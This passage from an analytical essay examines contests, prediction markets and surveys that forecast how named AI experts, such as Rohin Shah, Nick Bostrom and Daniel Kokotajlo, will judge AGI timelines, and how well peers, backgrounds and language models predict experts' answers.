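Ben Rachbach, who worked at Ought and couldn't win a prize, did give absolute probabilities. He thought there was a 25% chance that a majority already agreed and a 60% chance that the condition would not be met by 2100. He gave 60% mainly because he saw a 50% chance of a global catastrophe that would stop people thinking about AI safety. Shah put that risk closer to 10%, but said the comment had moved him towards "after 2100".

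Shah may have taken the possibility of a catastrophe of this kind from Rachbach and assigned it his own probability, rather than deferring to Rachbach's 60%. His written prior had not mentioned such a catastrophe. Adding a 10% risk of one to his original 35% gives 0.35 + 0.65 × 0.10 = 41.5%, close to the 40% he settled on, though he didn't say that he had calculated it this way.

The prize for changing his thinking went to Jacob Pfau. Because of the draw, this doesn't show that Pfau's comment moved Shah the most.

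### The 0.1% was partly a slip

The entrant who had warned against huge updates also objected that Shah couldn't justify 99.9% confidence that majority agreement hadn't already happened. In some experiments, the entrant had found that he was right about 95% of the time when he would be "very surprised" to be wrong.

Shah agreed that 0.1% was far too confident. He had intended to reply that he had meant 1%, and that Elicit had no option for "already happened" when he made the distribution. Then he reread his notes, found the 0.1% there, and said he wasn't sure what had happened.

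If 1% is a better record of what Shah believed, his prior becomes 1%, 64% and 35%, and the divergence of his posterior from it falls from 0.08 to 0.02. The comments would still have moved him from 1% to 3%, but about three quarters of the original 0.08 would have come from correcting a number that he might have corrected himself on a second reading.

Perez's lead over the no-change baseline also shrinks. If Shah had started from 1% and Perez had multiplied that by four, Perez's prediction and the unchanged prior would both have had a divergence of about 0.02. This is only a rough guide, since commenters might have pushed less hard on a prior of 1%, but it makes it hard to tell whether the best entrant understood Shah's thinking or mainly noticed, as many others did, that one of his numbers was too low.

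Forecasters can predict how an expert will update by spotting mistakes in her prior, but this becomes less useful the more carefully she constructs it. An expert who has published a timeline and defended it for years will have made fewer such mistakes. Shah could easily have fixed this by rereading his prior a day later, before anyone made predictions. Van Nostrand's three-minute priors in the Foretold experiment had a similar problem.

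### Adopting the predicted posterior nine times out of ten

Ought wanted to learn whether contests like this could save work for people like Shah. Shah wanted to know what he would think if he had more evidence and arguments but reasoned by the same basic principles. In real use, he would study the arguments and form his own posterior for only one question in ten, and for the other nine he would skim the main arguments and adopt the predicted posterior.

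Shah would need 20 to 50 hours to answer ten questions, at two to five hours for each posterior. Under the proposal, he would spend two to five hours on one question and briefly skim the rest. As in the Foretold experiment, this works only if the forecasters can't tell in advance which question he will study.

The proposal doesn't specify which prediction Shah should adopt. Ought could tell that Perez's was the closest only because Shah had produced a posterior to compare it with. For the nine questions he skipped, there would be no posterior and so no way to pick a winner. He could average the entries or follow whoever had predicted him best in the past, though it would take many contests to identify that person.

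Averaging the entrants' predictions would have misled Shah about the probability of "after 2100 or never". If every entrant lowered it at least as much as Perez did, the average was 31% or less. Adopting that average would have moved Shah down from 35%, whereas his own study of the same comments moved him up to 40%. He would have done better to keep his prior on that part of the forecast. One contest can't show how often this would happen, but it shows that skimming the arguments and adopting the crowd's prediction could leave an expert further from his considered view than doing nothing.

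Shah would also have had to trust the entrants' knowledge of him. He would then have held a view whose supporting arguments he had only skimmed, and would have had trouble defending the 31% if a colleague had challenged it.

Ought seems never to have reported a trial of the nine-in-ten arrangement, with Shah or anyone else. The closest thing was *Delegate a forecast*, a sister project that began the same month, in which Ought's staff offered to spend up to an hour forecasting any numerical question readers sent in. One reader asked when OpenAI would have earned $100 million from selling access to its models, assuming it ever did, and the staff's median was April 2022. But the staff were forecasting the event itself, not what the reader would conclude after more research, and readers had not committed to adopting the answer.

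By October 2020, Ought planned to automate much of the work. *Judgmental forecasting today* (2020) describes a system that would reason as people would "if we knew more, were wiser, and had more time", which is close to what Shah had wanted from the entrants. Elicit would learn from users' reasoning and feedback, and would gradually take over more of the thinking. Ought considered human work too expensive at the scale it had in mind, but admitted that it had no compelling proposal for training such a system. By August 2022, Ought was describing Elicit as an AI research assistant, and over the previous year had built it to support scientific literature reviews.

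### Shah's view four years later

In 2024, Shah added a comment beneath his original reasoning on Ought's post. He thought it was still unlikely that a majority of AGI researchers met his criteria. The obstacle was question 2, as he had expected, because he doubted researchers would bring up instrumental convergence in the kind of conversation he had imagined.

A 2025 survey of 111 AI experts, cited in The Right Questions' podcast episode *The Builders Are Racing Blind* (2026), provides some support for this. Only 21% of respondents had heard of instrumental convergence, while 78% agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. These figures are only suggestive because the respondents were not the 2,000 top researchers in Shah's definition.

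If Shah's 2024 judgment is right, a majority almost certainly did not agree in 2020 either, so the commenters moved him further from the truth when they persuaded him to raise "already true" from 0.1% to 3%. Raising it may still have been reasonable given what he knew then, because he was not certain enough to justify 0.1%. But an entrant who expected the commenters to persuade him earned a better score for it.

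Shah also concluded that he had chosen the wrong question. He had wanted to know when AI researchers would take the risks seriously enough to influence companies and governments, and he thought a question closer to that concern would have resolved "yes" by 2024, probably in 2023. He had overlooked that a few experts might understand the problems in depth while many others only voiced support. Governments could then get good advice even if the fraction in his definition never came close to one half. A perfect prediction of his posterior would not have revealed this mistake, because his posterior was a forecast on the same question.

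## Platform questions about what a named expert will say

Ought could pick a winner because Shah had agreed to write down his revised forecast and did so. Forecasting platforms also host questions about what a named person will say, but that person may never have agreed to answer. Such a question can then be scored only if someone can work out the answer from the person's public statements.

### Predicting Buck's prediction

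A Metaculus question that resembled Shah's contest asked forecasters to predict what someone called Buck would conclude about the computing power of the largest machine-learning training run before 2030. It opened on 30 June 2020, and its 23 forecasters had until 8 July to make their predictions. Metaculus planned to resolve the question on 26 July, which gave Buck up to 18 more days to inform himself.

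The final Community Prediction had a median of 12.3, with the middle half of the probability between 9.04 and 16.4, and 6.2% above 30. These figures are hard to interpret because the question's title gives no unit. A later Metaculus question on much the same quantity, *What will be the maximum compute (in petaFLOPS-days) ever used*, uses petaFLOPS-days. One petaFLOPS-day is the work done in a day by a machine that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second. That question resolved at 321,000 for one of its dates, so 12.3 is far too low to be a plain count in that unit. The figure may have been a logarithm, or a count in some much larger unit.

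The forecasters' uncertainty about Buck's answer depends on which it was:

| If 12.3 was… | Ratio of upper to lower quartile |
|---|---|
| a count in a larger unit | 1.8 |
| a natural logarithm | about 1,600 |
| a base-10 logarithm | about 23 million |

The same curve could therefore come from people who were fairly sure what Buck would say or from people who had almost no idea.

The question resolved as Ambiguous, so it gives no evidence on whether the forecasters understood him. After 2030, someone could compare 12.3 with the largest actual training run, but this would test the forecasters' knowledge of computing trends.

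To test the forecasters' knowledge of Buck, the organiser would have needed a number from him in the right unit after an agreed amount of research, because "informed" could mean anything from Van Nostrand's 45 minutes to Shah's several hours. The organiser would also have needed Buck's estimate from before the research, to check whether the forecasters did better than the no-change baseline.

### When will Nick Bostrom say that AGI exists?

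In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which superforecasters and experts forecast long-run risks. One question was when Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, would affirm that AGI exists. The question is about AI timelines, but it resolves on Bostrom's judgment instead of a definition of AGI.

An expert's verdict is probably attractive because written criteria for AGI can misclassify systems. The tournament also had a question about "advanced AI", which required a single system to pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer questions across many fields, solve interview-level programming problems, and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* within 100 hours of play. A system might meet all of these criteria and still be unable to do most jobs, or it might be able to do most jobs but never have been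 tested on *Montezuma's Revenge*. A well-informed judge can allow for cases that nobody thought of in 2022.

But forecasters then have to predict Bostrom's judgment as well as the technology. He might set a stricter standard than they would, or wait for years to be sure. He might also decide early, if a system impressed him before it could do much of the economy's work.

Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports the median forecasts and answers to a survey that the organisers ran after the tournament. The survey included a direct question about AGI, defined as cheap AI systems that can fully substitute for human labour, or that transform the world as profoundly as such systems would.

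| | Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | AGI by 2070 (survey) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% | 13% |
| All experts | 3% | 45.5% | 85% | 25% |
| AI experts only | 9% | 46% | 87% | 20% |

Only five AI experts answered the Bostrom question, so their 9% and 46% could change a good deal with one more respondent.

The last column looks odd beside the others. An event can't be less likely to happen by 2070 than by 2050, yet superforecasters gave 20.5% to Bostrom affirming AGI by 2050 and only 13% to AGI existing by 2070. Write T for the technology existing by 2070 under the survey's definition, and B for Bostrom having affirmed AGI by then. Then

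P(B) = P(T) × P(B | T) + P(not T) × P(B | not T)

P(T) is 0.13, and P(B) must be at least 0.205. Even if Bostrom were certain to affirm AGI once the technology existed, the probability that he would affirm it without the technology, P(B | not T), would have to be at least (0.205 − 0.13)/0.87, or about 9%. Interpolating linearly between the superforecasters' figures for 2050 and 2100 gives a P(B) of 42% in 2070, which raises that minimum to about a third. Taken at face value, these figures imply that the superforecasters saw a substantial chance that Bostrom would declare AGI while people were still doing work that AI couldn't. For the full group of experts, the minimum is 27% even without interpolation.

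These calculations treat each group's medians as the beliefs of one coherent person, which they aren't. Most of the 78 superforecasters who answered the survey question had not forecast Bostrom's verdict. The survey also had no rewards for accuracy and no team discussion, and Hadshar found contradictions within it. For example, superforecasters gave 3.8% to a year of more than 15% economic growth by 2070 when the survey called this "transformative AI", but only 3% to the same growth by 2100 when it didn't. But that contradiction is much smaller than the gap on AGI, and ChatGPT's release during the survey would more likely have raised forecasts than lowered them. So many forecasters probably expected Bostrom's standard to be looser than the survey's.

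They also seem to have expected his standard to be stricter than the four-part test. The superforecasters' median date for a system that passes the test was 2060. A straight line between their Bostrom forecasts reaches 50% around 2077, 17 years later. For all experts, the dates are 2046 and about 2056. Some of this delay could come from the technology and some from Bostrom's caution, but the forecasts don't show how much comes from each. The organisers could have found out by also asking for the probability that Bostrom would affirm AGI within a year of a system passing the test.

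During the tournament, the standard deviation of AI experts' forecasts roughly tripled on the question about Bostrom and rose by about a third on the date of advanced AI. Among superforecasters, it fell by around 40% on both questions. There were so few AI experts that one person's revision could account for the tripling, but discussion may also have given them more ways to disagree about what Bostrom would accept.

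Another problem with the forecasts for 2100 is that Bostrom, who was born in 1973, would be 127 by the end of that year. Forecasters who gave a 75% or higher chance that he would affirm AGI by then were probably predicting whether AGI would exist by roughly his standards, not whether he would announce it, unless they expected AI to extend his life. His personal caution matters a great deal for the 2030 forecasts, because a system might be only months old and experts might still be arguing about it.

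### Would new models lengthen Daniel Kokotajlo's timeline?

Daniel Kokotajlo is a researcher who forecasts AI development. On 3 April 2025, he and his co-authors published *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress. Soon afterwards, a user of Manifold, a prediction market that runs on play money called mana (Ṁ), set up a bet on whether that year's models would disappoint him. Manifold's *2025 SOTA LLM releases cause Kokotajlo to increase AGI timeline estimate?* (2025) is the most direct example of forecasters predicting how a named expert's AI timeline would change. ("SOTA" stands for state of the art, and "LLM" for large language model.)

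The market would resolve YES if Kokotajlo publicly and clearly attributed a longer AGI timeline to leading models released after 3 April. It would resolve NO if he said the models had not changed his timeline or had shortened it, if he blamed a delay on something else, such as a war in Taiwan, or if he made no relevant comment by the end of the year. Conflicting statements would cancel the market. The criteria didn't define AGI, so presumably his own definition would apply.

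Traders found several gaps in these rules. One couldn't tell whether an "increase" meant a longer timeline or faster progress, and the creator said it meant a longer timeline. Another argued that the model in *AI 2027* would give the same dates whatever happened in 2025. The creator replied that the market was about Kokotajlo's personal timeline, which could change even if the published model didn't. A trader who had just bet on NO wanted to exclude GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released before *AI 2027* came out. The creator agreed and added the 3 April cutoff.

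A harder problem was how much of the change the new models had to cause. One trader recalled that Kokotajlo had moved his median from 2027 to 2028 shortly after GPT-4.5's release and said that the model significantly influenced the move without directly causing it. The trader wondered whether a similar remark about a later model would be enough. The creator decided that "slightly influenced" or anything stronger would count, but "just barely influenced" would not.

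This rule depends on Kokotajlo choosing his adverbs carefully. He had no reason to use the creator's scale, and someone who thought a new model accounted for a tenth of his revision could reasonably use either phrase. A numerical rule, such as requiring the models to account for at least a quarter of the change, would be clearer. But people rarely divide up their reasons that precisely, so someone would probably have had to ask him for the figure.

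In November, Kokotajlo replied to a post about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model. He wrote that his and his co-authors' timelines had already been longer than 2027 when they published, and that "now they are a bit longer still". One trader thought this seemed to meet the criteria. However, the creator's rule was about how much new models had contributed to the change, and "a bit" describes only its size. Even a one-month change could be due entirely to new models. Kokotajlo was replying to a post about a new model, which suggests that new models played a part, but he did not say what caused the change.

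Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) is an example of clear attribution. Its author, a researcher at an AI safety organisation, sets out how fast AI might have progressed in 2025, compares this with what happened, and concludes that AGI before 2029 is now substantially less likely. The traders would have had little to argue about if Kokotajlo had published a similar post.

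### What the price could show

In late July, the market price implied a 41% chance of YES, with ten traders. By mid-December it implied 90%, with 20 traders and Ṁ578 traded in total. That total is less than the Ṁ1,000 in play money that Manifold was offering each new user, so one confident person could have moved the price a long way. The market was still open in mid-December, so the 90% is only the traders' estimate of how the creator would rule.

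The rule about silence makes the price harder to interpret. To bet on YES in July, a trader had to think that new models would lengthen Kokotajlo's timeline and that he would clearly say so. A trader who gave the first an 82% chance and the second 50% would arrive at 41%, and so would one who reversed those numbers, despite having a very different view of Kokotajlo's beliefs. A price below 50% therefore didn't mean that traders expected his timeline to stay the same or shorten.

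The creator could have made a rule to cancel the market and return everyone's mana if Kokotajlo stayed silent. The price would then estimate the chance that his timeline had lengthened, given that he said something clear. For the trader who gave 82% and 50%, the right price would rise from 41% to 82% if Kokotajlo's chance of speaking didn't depend on what he concluded. That is doubtful, because people have more to announce when they have changed their minds. Asking him for a probability distribution at the start and end of the year would be better than either rule, though he would have to agree to it.

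Some markets avoid this problem by being about the statement itself. One option in Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?*, which stood at 98.3% at one point, is that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz will write a post mentioning the AI company Safe Superintelligence (SSI). Anyone can check this by searching his blog, but a mention reveals almost nothing about what he believes. Another option, at 93%, is that the market's creator "will think" that AI systems have become significantly better at using computers since 2025. This option is about a belief, but traders have to trust the creator to report it honestly.

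### Experts and creators who can affect the result

The creator of the Kokotajlo market tagged him in the comments and invited him to reply. This was a sensible way to get a clear answer, but it would also have let him influence the outcome, because he could have bet on the market and then settled it with one sentence. Even an honest expert might choose different words after learning that one group of traders wins if he says "slightly" and the other wins if he says "just barely".

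Seeing the price would have given Kokotajlo little reason to change his timeline because it was a forecast of his own view. The predictions that Van Nostrand saw were also forecasts of Van Nostrand's own view.

An expert can also change a market's terms. Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* came from a disagreement between the AI researchers Paul Christiano, who gave less than 8% to an AI winning gold by 2025, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who gave more than 16%. The creator updated the list of qualifying years after Christiano commented on it. The market would resolve YES if either man acknowledged that an AI had succeeded, so Yudkowsky alone could trigger the outcome that made his own forecast look better. Requiring Christiano's agreement would have been a stricter test, but he could have withheld it.

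Rob Toews, who writes about AI for *Forbes* and judges his own forecasts, predicted that talk of AGI and superintelligence would become less fashionable in 2026. The creator of the Manifold market *Discourse about AGI and superintelligence will become less fashionable and less common* promised to resolve it according to Toews's year-end verdict, even if others disagreed, and felt free to bet because Toews would decide the outcome. Traders had to predict both the state of public discussion and how generously Toews would grade his own prediction. At one point they put the chance of YES at 63%.

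Using more experts makes a question less dependent on one person. In Manifold's *I make a contribution to AI safety*, the creator needs an endorsement from at least one "high profile" alignment researcher, which includes anyone who has written a sequence of posts in the library of either of two forums. With so many possible endorsers, one person's silence hardly matters, but the result depends on whichever of them is easiest to impress, so it is weak evidence of what researchers in general think. Manifold's *Will AGI create a consensus among experts* instead requires broad agreement on a plan for developing AI safely. Three leading AI systems would judge whether researchers had reached it, so traders also have to predict how those systems will interpret the researchers' statements.

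A market can also pay out according to a person's stated probability. Manifold's *Will pre-2026 AI out-forecast the Metaculus community?* was about whether an AI system would beat Metaculus's Community Prediction before 2026. If there was no clear result, the market would resolve to the creator's credence that an existing system could beat the Community Prediction after four months of one engineer's work. If that credence was 70%, each YES share would pay 70% of its full value.

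Ignoring the value of waiting for a payout, the fair price is

P(clear success) + P(no clear result) × (expected credence)

Suppose a trader gives 10% to a clear success, 10% to a clear failure and 80% to neither, and expects the creator's credence to be 50%. The fair price is 0.10 + 0.80 × 0.50 = 50%. The market's actual price fell from 60% in April 2025 to 47% in October, which could mean that traders expected less of the technology, a less favorable opinion of it from the creator, or both.

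This design avoids silence and vague wording because the creator has to state a number. The creator also promised not to trade. Someone could apply the design to AI timelines by asking an expert to state, on a fixed date, her probability of AGI before 2035, using a definition she had accepted in advance. The market price would be a direct forecast of her belief. She would still have to stay away from the market until she answered.

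## Predicting groups of experts from peers, backgrounds and question wording

A bet on what one expert will say can fail because the expert says nothing. Surveys mostly avoid this because their respondents have agreed to answer. Some also ask respondents to guess how their colleagues will answer, which shows how well experts know the views of their own field. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament also had superforecasters and experts predict each other's forecasts. None of the peer predictions below is about AGI timelines, but one set is about a closely related topic.

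### Guessing colleagues' answers about digital minds

*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) surveyed 67 people in early 2025 about computer systems capable of subjective experience. Participants estimated the probability that someone would create such a system by 2040, counting only systems whose capacity for welfare was at least roughly that of a typical human. They also predicted the median answer of the other experts in their own group, and could earn more money if these predictions were more accurate.

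| Group | People | Average prediction | Actual median | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital-minds researchers | 18 | 42% | 50.5% | 0.14 |
| AI research and policy experts | 18 | 32% | 50% | 0.01 |
| Philosophers and scientists | 20 | 33.2% | 35% | 0.57 |
| Forecasting experts | 7 | 30.4% | 15% | not given |
| Non-experts | 4 | 32% | 31.5% | 0.55 |

The p-value is the chance of a gap at least this large if the group had no real tendency to guess too high or too low. Only the AI experts' 18-point underestimate is hard to explain by chance. The last two groups are too small to tell us much, since the median of seven forecasters is the fourth-highest answer.

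The predictions varied much less than the answers. Four of the five groups predicted between 30% and 33% on average, while the actual medians ranged from 15% to 50.5%. If everyone had written 32%, the philosophers and scientists would have missed by 3 points and the non-experts by half a point. Their accuracy may mean only that their medians happened to be close to the number most people guess. A group's average prediction can also be right when its members are wrong, for example if half guess 13% and half guess 53%.

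Caviola and Saad offer several explanations for the underestimates. Participants may have thought they had special insight, or that their colleagues were too conservative. Social or professional pressure may stop people from voicing short timelines, which makes them seem rarer than they are. The survey may also have attracted people with short timelines, and participants may not have allowed for this. None of these explains why the forecasters guessed too high, but there were only seven of them, so that result may be due to chance.

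Digital minds differ from AGI, which in this survey meant AI that can do nearly all economically valuable work at least as well as people. The median participant gave a 27.5% chance that digital minds would come before AGI. Several based their dates for digital minds partly on their AI timelines, but they also had to decide whether a computer could be conscious. An AI expert could know her colleagues' AGI timelines perfectly and still be off by 18 points in predicting their answers about digital minds because she had misjudged their views on consciousness. The explanation about social pressure applies more easily to AGI timelines, since researchers might keep quiet about short ones for the same reasons.

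### A field that guesses "about half"

An earlier survey tested peer predictions on many more questions. In May and June 2022, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues asked researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that produced language models, whether they agreed with 32 statements (*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, 2022). Respondents also predicted what share of the field would agree, choosing one of five ranges from 0–20% to 80–100%. The analysis covers 327 people who had each co-authored at least two recent papers in the field's main venues.

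Their largest error was about scaling. They expected 47% to agree that existing techniques, given enough computing power and data, could solve practically any important problem in NLP, but only 17% did. Their predictions about AGI were close to the actual results, in which 58% agreed that AGI should be a significant priority for NLP researchers and 57% agreed that recent work was a significant step towards it. Michael and colleagues conclude that NLP researchers know AGI is controversial.

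That may be too generous, because respondents predicted a roughly even split on many other subjects as well:

| Statement | Average prediction | Actual agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling can solve practically any important NLP problem | 47% | 17% |
| The main ethical problems come down to data quality and accuracy | 47% | 25% |
| Text-only tests can measure language understanding | 47% | 36% |
| A model trained only on text could understand language | 49% | 51% |
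| Anonymous review justifies limits on sharing papers early | 51% | 63% |
| NLP should draw more on neighbouring sciences | 53% | 82% |

These six are the clearest examples. On some other statements, respondents' predictions were further from 50%. For instance, they expected 65% to agree that the field focuses too much on benchmarks, and 88% did. But someone who answers "about half" to most contested questions will be right about AGI whenever opinion on AGI is evenly split.

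Individual researchers predicting their own field's views missed by about 19 to 21 percentage points on average, depending on how confident they said they were. The most confident group did worst. Always choosing the middle range, counted as 50%, would have missed by only about 16 points, based on the published agreement rates.

Some of the error may come from the sample. The respondents were about 5% of the people who qualified, and researchers in the United States and those in academia were probably overrepresented. A researcher could therefore have predicted the whole field accurately and still been marked wrong.

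The survey suggests caution when a researcher says what "most people in the field" expect. It isn't evidence about timelines, because it did not define AGI or ask for dates.

### What a background reveals

Where a researcher works and where she studied may be weak predictors of her views. In the NLP survey, the strongest correlation between any background variable and any opinion was −0.25, with industry researchers less likely to think that private firms have too much influence. Opinions varied more within each background group than between groups.

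Location helped predict answers to some questions. In the United States, 61% of respondents agreed that a text-only model could understand language in some non-trivial sense, compared with 31% in Europe. Guessing "yes" for US respondents and "no" for European respondents would have been right more than 60% of the time, while guessing the same answer for everyone would have been right about half the time.

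A related opinion can be a better predictor. Among people who thought AGI should be a priority, 74% thought recent progress was leading towards it, compared with 37% of the rest. Someone who knew the first opinion could guess the second correctly about 69% of the time, compared with 57% for someone who always guessed "yes".

The best evidence on timelines themselves is *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022), which surveyed machine-learning researchers, mostly in late 2019. It asked about human-level machine intelligence, defined as machines that can collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median human paid to do them. The 289 researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2060.

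Zhang and colleagues then tested what predicted each person's 50% date. They report that people with undergraduate degrees from Asia had timelines 49% shorter than people with undergraduate degrees from North America. They also asked some respondents how likely the technology was within 10, 20 and 50 years, and others how many years it would take to become 10%, 50% and 90% likely. They report that the second wording produced timelines 57% shorter than the first.

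Both percentages seem to be regression coefficients, −0.495 and −0.570, read directly as percentages. But the regression predicted the logarithm of the number of years, so a coefficient b multiplies the years by e^b:

e^−0.495 ≈ 0.61 and e^−0.570 ≈ 0.57

The differences are therefore about 39% and 43%, but both are uncertain. Zhang and colleagues ask anyone who cites the results to mention that none would remain significant after a Holm correction, a stricter standard for studies that test many variables at once. Their text and table are also inconsistent about whether studying in Asia was still significant once the model included every variable. However, a 2016 survey by Grace and colleagues also found both differences, which makes them more believable.

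Citation counts, working in academia and familiarity with AI safety did not significantly predict researchers' timelines. Their forecasts of nearer milestones, such as an AI writing a bestselling novel, also did not correlate significantly with their timelines, although each researcher forecast only three milestones. Familiarity with AI safety may matter more for views on risk. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, those who knew least about AI safety were the least concerned about catastrophe.

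### Why a 39% difference says little about one person

Zhang and colleagues do not report how much of the variance in timelines their regressions explain, but it can be roughly estimated from the coefficients and their standard errors. Question wording accounts for about 3% of the variance in the logarithm of the years, and the contrast between Asia and North America accounts for between 1% and 2%.

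These shares are small because individual answers are so far apart. If the two wordings went to about equal numbers of people, the standard error of 0.195 on the wording effect implies a standard deviation of about

0.195 × √289 / 2 ≈ 1.66

in the logarithm, or a factor of about five in years. Suppose that a typical North American graduate expects human-level machine intelligence in 50 years. If the logarithms follow a bell curve, about two thirds of North American graduates would then give answers between 10 and 260 years. A typical graduate from Asia would say about 30 years, which is well inside that range. If someone picked one researcher at random from each group, the one who had studied in Asia would have the shorter timeline about 58% of the time. A coin toss would get 50%.

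The same difference is much more useful for predicting a group's typical answer, because individual variation largely averages out. An organiser who surveys 500 graduates from each region can be fairly confident which group will have the shorter timeline. Correctly predicting a survey's median is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster understands any particular expert.

Question wording affects experts' answers as much as region does. The same researcher could plausibly give two different timelines on the same day, depending on how someone asked. Changing the definition can have an even larger effect, as in the gap between 2047 and 2116 that Sarma and colleagues cite. Anyone predicting an expert's survey answer should therefore find out the exact question before studying her career.

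An expert's earlier answer should predict her current one better than her background does. Zhang and colleagues contacted participants in the 2016 survey and matched 49 of them to their earlier answers. The question for this group used a stricter definition, which required unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The year by which the group's combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this moved from 2062 to 2076, but the change was not statistically significant.

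The result also depended on the wording. Among the 27 people who gave years for fixed probabilities, the median wait for a 50% chance fell from 47 years to 40, which put the date slightly earlier, but the overall change was not significant (p = 0.86). Among the 22 who gave probabilities for fixed years, the median probability within 40 years fell from 22% to 10%, and the overall change was significant (p = 0.03). A prediction made in 2016 of how these researchers would revise their timelines could therefore have been right for one group and wrong for the other. A steady group median doesn't mean that the no-change baseline worked for individuals, who may have moved in opposite directions.

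### Language models as predictors

A language model can use much more information about an expert than a degree and a job title. In the most informative test so far, Graham, Harvey and Jha (2026), in *CFOs Meet LLMs*, had GPT-5.4 play the chief financial officers (CFOs) of particular companies on particular dates. The model predicted 6,075 ratings of optimism about the US economy, on a scale from 0 to 100, that real CFOs had given between 2002 and 2025. It received a profile of the person and the company, could search the web, and was told to ignore anything after the survey date. If the person had answered before, it also saw up to 12 of their earlier scores.

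The model's predictions varied much more when it had those earlier scores. For first-time respondents, the predictions were only 0.26 times as spread out as the real answers, so nearly everyone got a similar score. For people with a history, the ratio was 0.90. A narrow spread can be reasonable, because the best guess about a stranger is usually close to the average. If predictions are well calibrated, the square of this ratio is the share of variance they explain, so 0.26 would mean about 7%. The 0.90 is harder to interpret, because predictions can be as spread out as the answers and still be matched to the wrong people.

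Graham and colleagues checked whether the model was merely repeating old answers. When they controlled for a CFO's previous answer, the model's predictions were still significantly related to the current one, so the predictions contained some information about how answers would change. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the predictions alone would beat the no-change baseline, because the regression's weights on the old answer and the prediction were fitted to the results.

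Models have done badly at predicting a person's answers when they weren't given that person's earlier answers. In *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts*, Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues (2026) surveyed six cybersecurity professionals about their use of AI, then had each of six language models play each professional ten times. The models were given details such as the person's role and industry. Their answers were not very similar to the real person's, and the overall score was zero in most cases. The professionals often disagreed with one another, while the models tended to give moderate, textbook answers. Six people is a tiny sample, and the models were much older than GPT-5.4, so newer ones might do better.

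The same researchers also had models simulate annual surveys of security staff from 2017 to 2025. The simulated answers hardly changed from year to year, although the real ones did. This is probably the more worrying result for predicting how experts will revise a timeline.

Studies of the general public have found a similar gap between groups and individuals. In *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), models reproduced the spread of a group's answers much better than they predicted any one member's, and their individual predictions were worse than simple statistical baselines. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) reports that the people simulated by six models did not combine answers the way real Americans do. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (Ku, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter test, in which a model is given a person's answers to some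 questions and must predict their answers to entirely different ones. This test would suit AI researchers well because their opinions on language models and AGI are closely related.

Other work uses models in place of experts without trying to predict any particular person. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) estimates risks with panels of invented specialists, and *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, calls simulated experts promising. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 models for their own estimates on a question from a 2023 survey of AI experts. Invented specialists have no real answers to check against, so panels of them can't show whether a model can predict what real experts believe.

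None of these tests concerns AI timelines. Many prominent AI researchers have published their timelines, so a model that named the right year might just be repeating an interview from its training data. Graham and colleagues avoided this problem because the CFOs' individual answers were never public, so GPT-5.4 could not have learned them in training. Private survey answers, like those of the 49 researchers who took part in both 2016 and 2019, would be a better test of timeline predictions, provided that the researchers agreed to their use.

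## Jacob Steinhardt's commissioned forecasts of AI benchmarks

In 2021, the research group of Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of AI progress on specific tests. These forecasts did not cover the arrival of AGI, and unlike the ones Van Nostrand saw, they were not about an expert's opinions. Steinhardt published his reaction that August, before anyone could check the forecasts.

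### Six questions on Hypermind

The questions ran on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. In *Updates and Lessons from AI Forecasting* (2021), Steinhardt explains that two of the six were about geopolitics, such as how the largest Chinese machine-learning experiment would compare in computing power with the largest American one. The other four asked for the best score any AI system would have reached on a benchmark (a standard test) by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025:

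- MATH, a set of hard high-school competition problems.
- MMLU, multiple-choice questions from school, college and professional exams in many subjects.
- Something Something v2, a test of recognising what happens in videos.
- Adversarial CIFAR-10, a test of classifying images that someone has altered to fool the system.

Each question had a $5,000 prize pool, and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy funded the project. Each benchmark had 60 to 70 participants, and Steinhardt later calculated that the average payout was about $20 for each yearly forecast. The incentive for the first year was weaker, because only $3,000 of the $30,000 total was for 2022. If Hypermind split that $3,000 evenly across the six questions, each participant could expect about $8 per question.

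Steinhardt called the participants professional forecasters, but Eli Lifland, who took part, noted that anyone seemed to be able to enter. He also complained that Hypermind limited how wide a forecast could be, which made both his forecasts and the crowd's look more confident than they should have.

### A big update of unknown size

The forecast for MATH surprised Steinhardt most. The best system then scored 6.9%, and he had expected the problems to stay hard for some time. The crowd's median forecast was 21% for 2023, 31% for 2024 and 52% for 2025. Steinhardt called this "a big update for me". He wasn't sure his own range for 2025 would have reached 50%, and he wrote, "I assume the forecasters are right and not me". The MMLU forecast also showed faster progress than he would have expected. Overall, he said he now expected more AI progress over the next four years than he had before.

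No results were in yet, so the forecasts must have caused this change. But nobody can calculate the size of the change or his weight of advice, because Steinhardt didn't write down a forecast before he saw the crowd's or give a revised one afterwards. Assuming that the forecasters were right would imply a weight of 1, but in the same post he said their numbers still seemed "wild" to him. He also described his earlier view after seeing the 52%, which may have affected how he remembered it.

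Steinhardt updated on the forecasters' figures alone. Hypermind's question pages contained very little reasoning, which Lifland blamed on the prize pool, since sharing a good argument helped rivals win the money. Steinhardt wrote that he was curious how the forecasters had arrived at their figures, so he was relying on the general reputation of paid forecasters.

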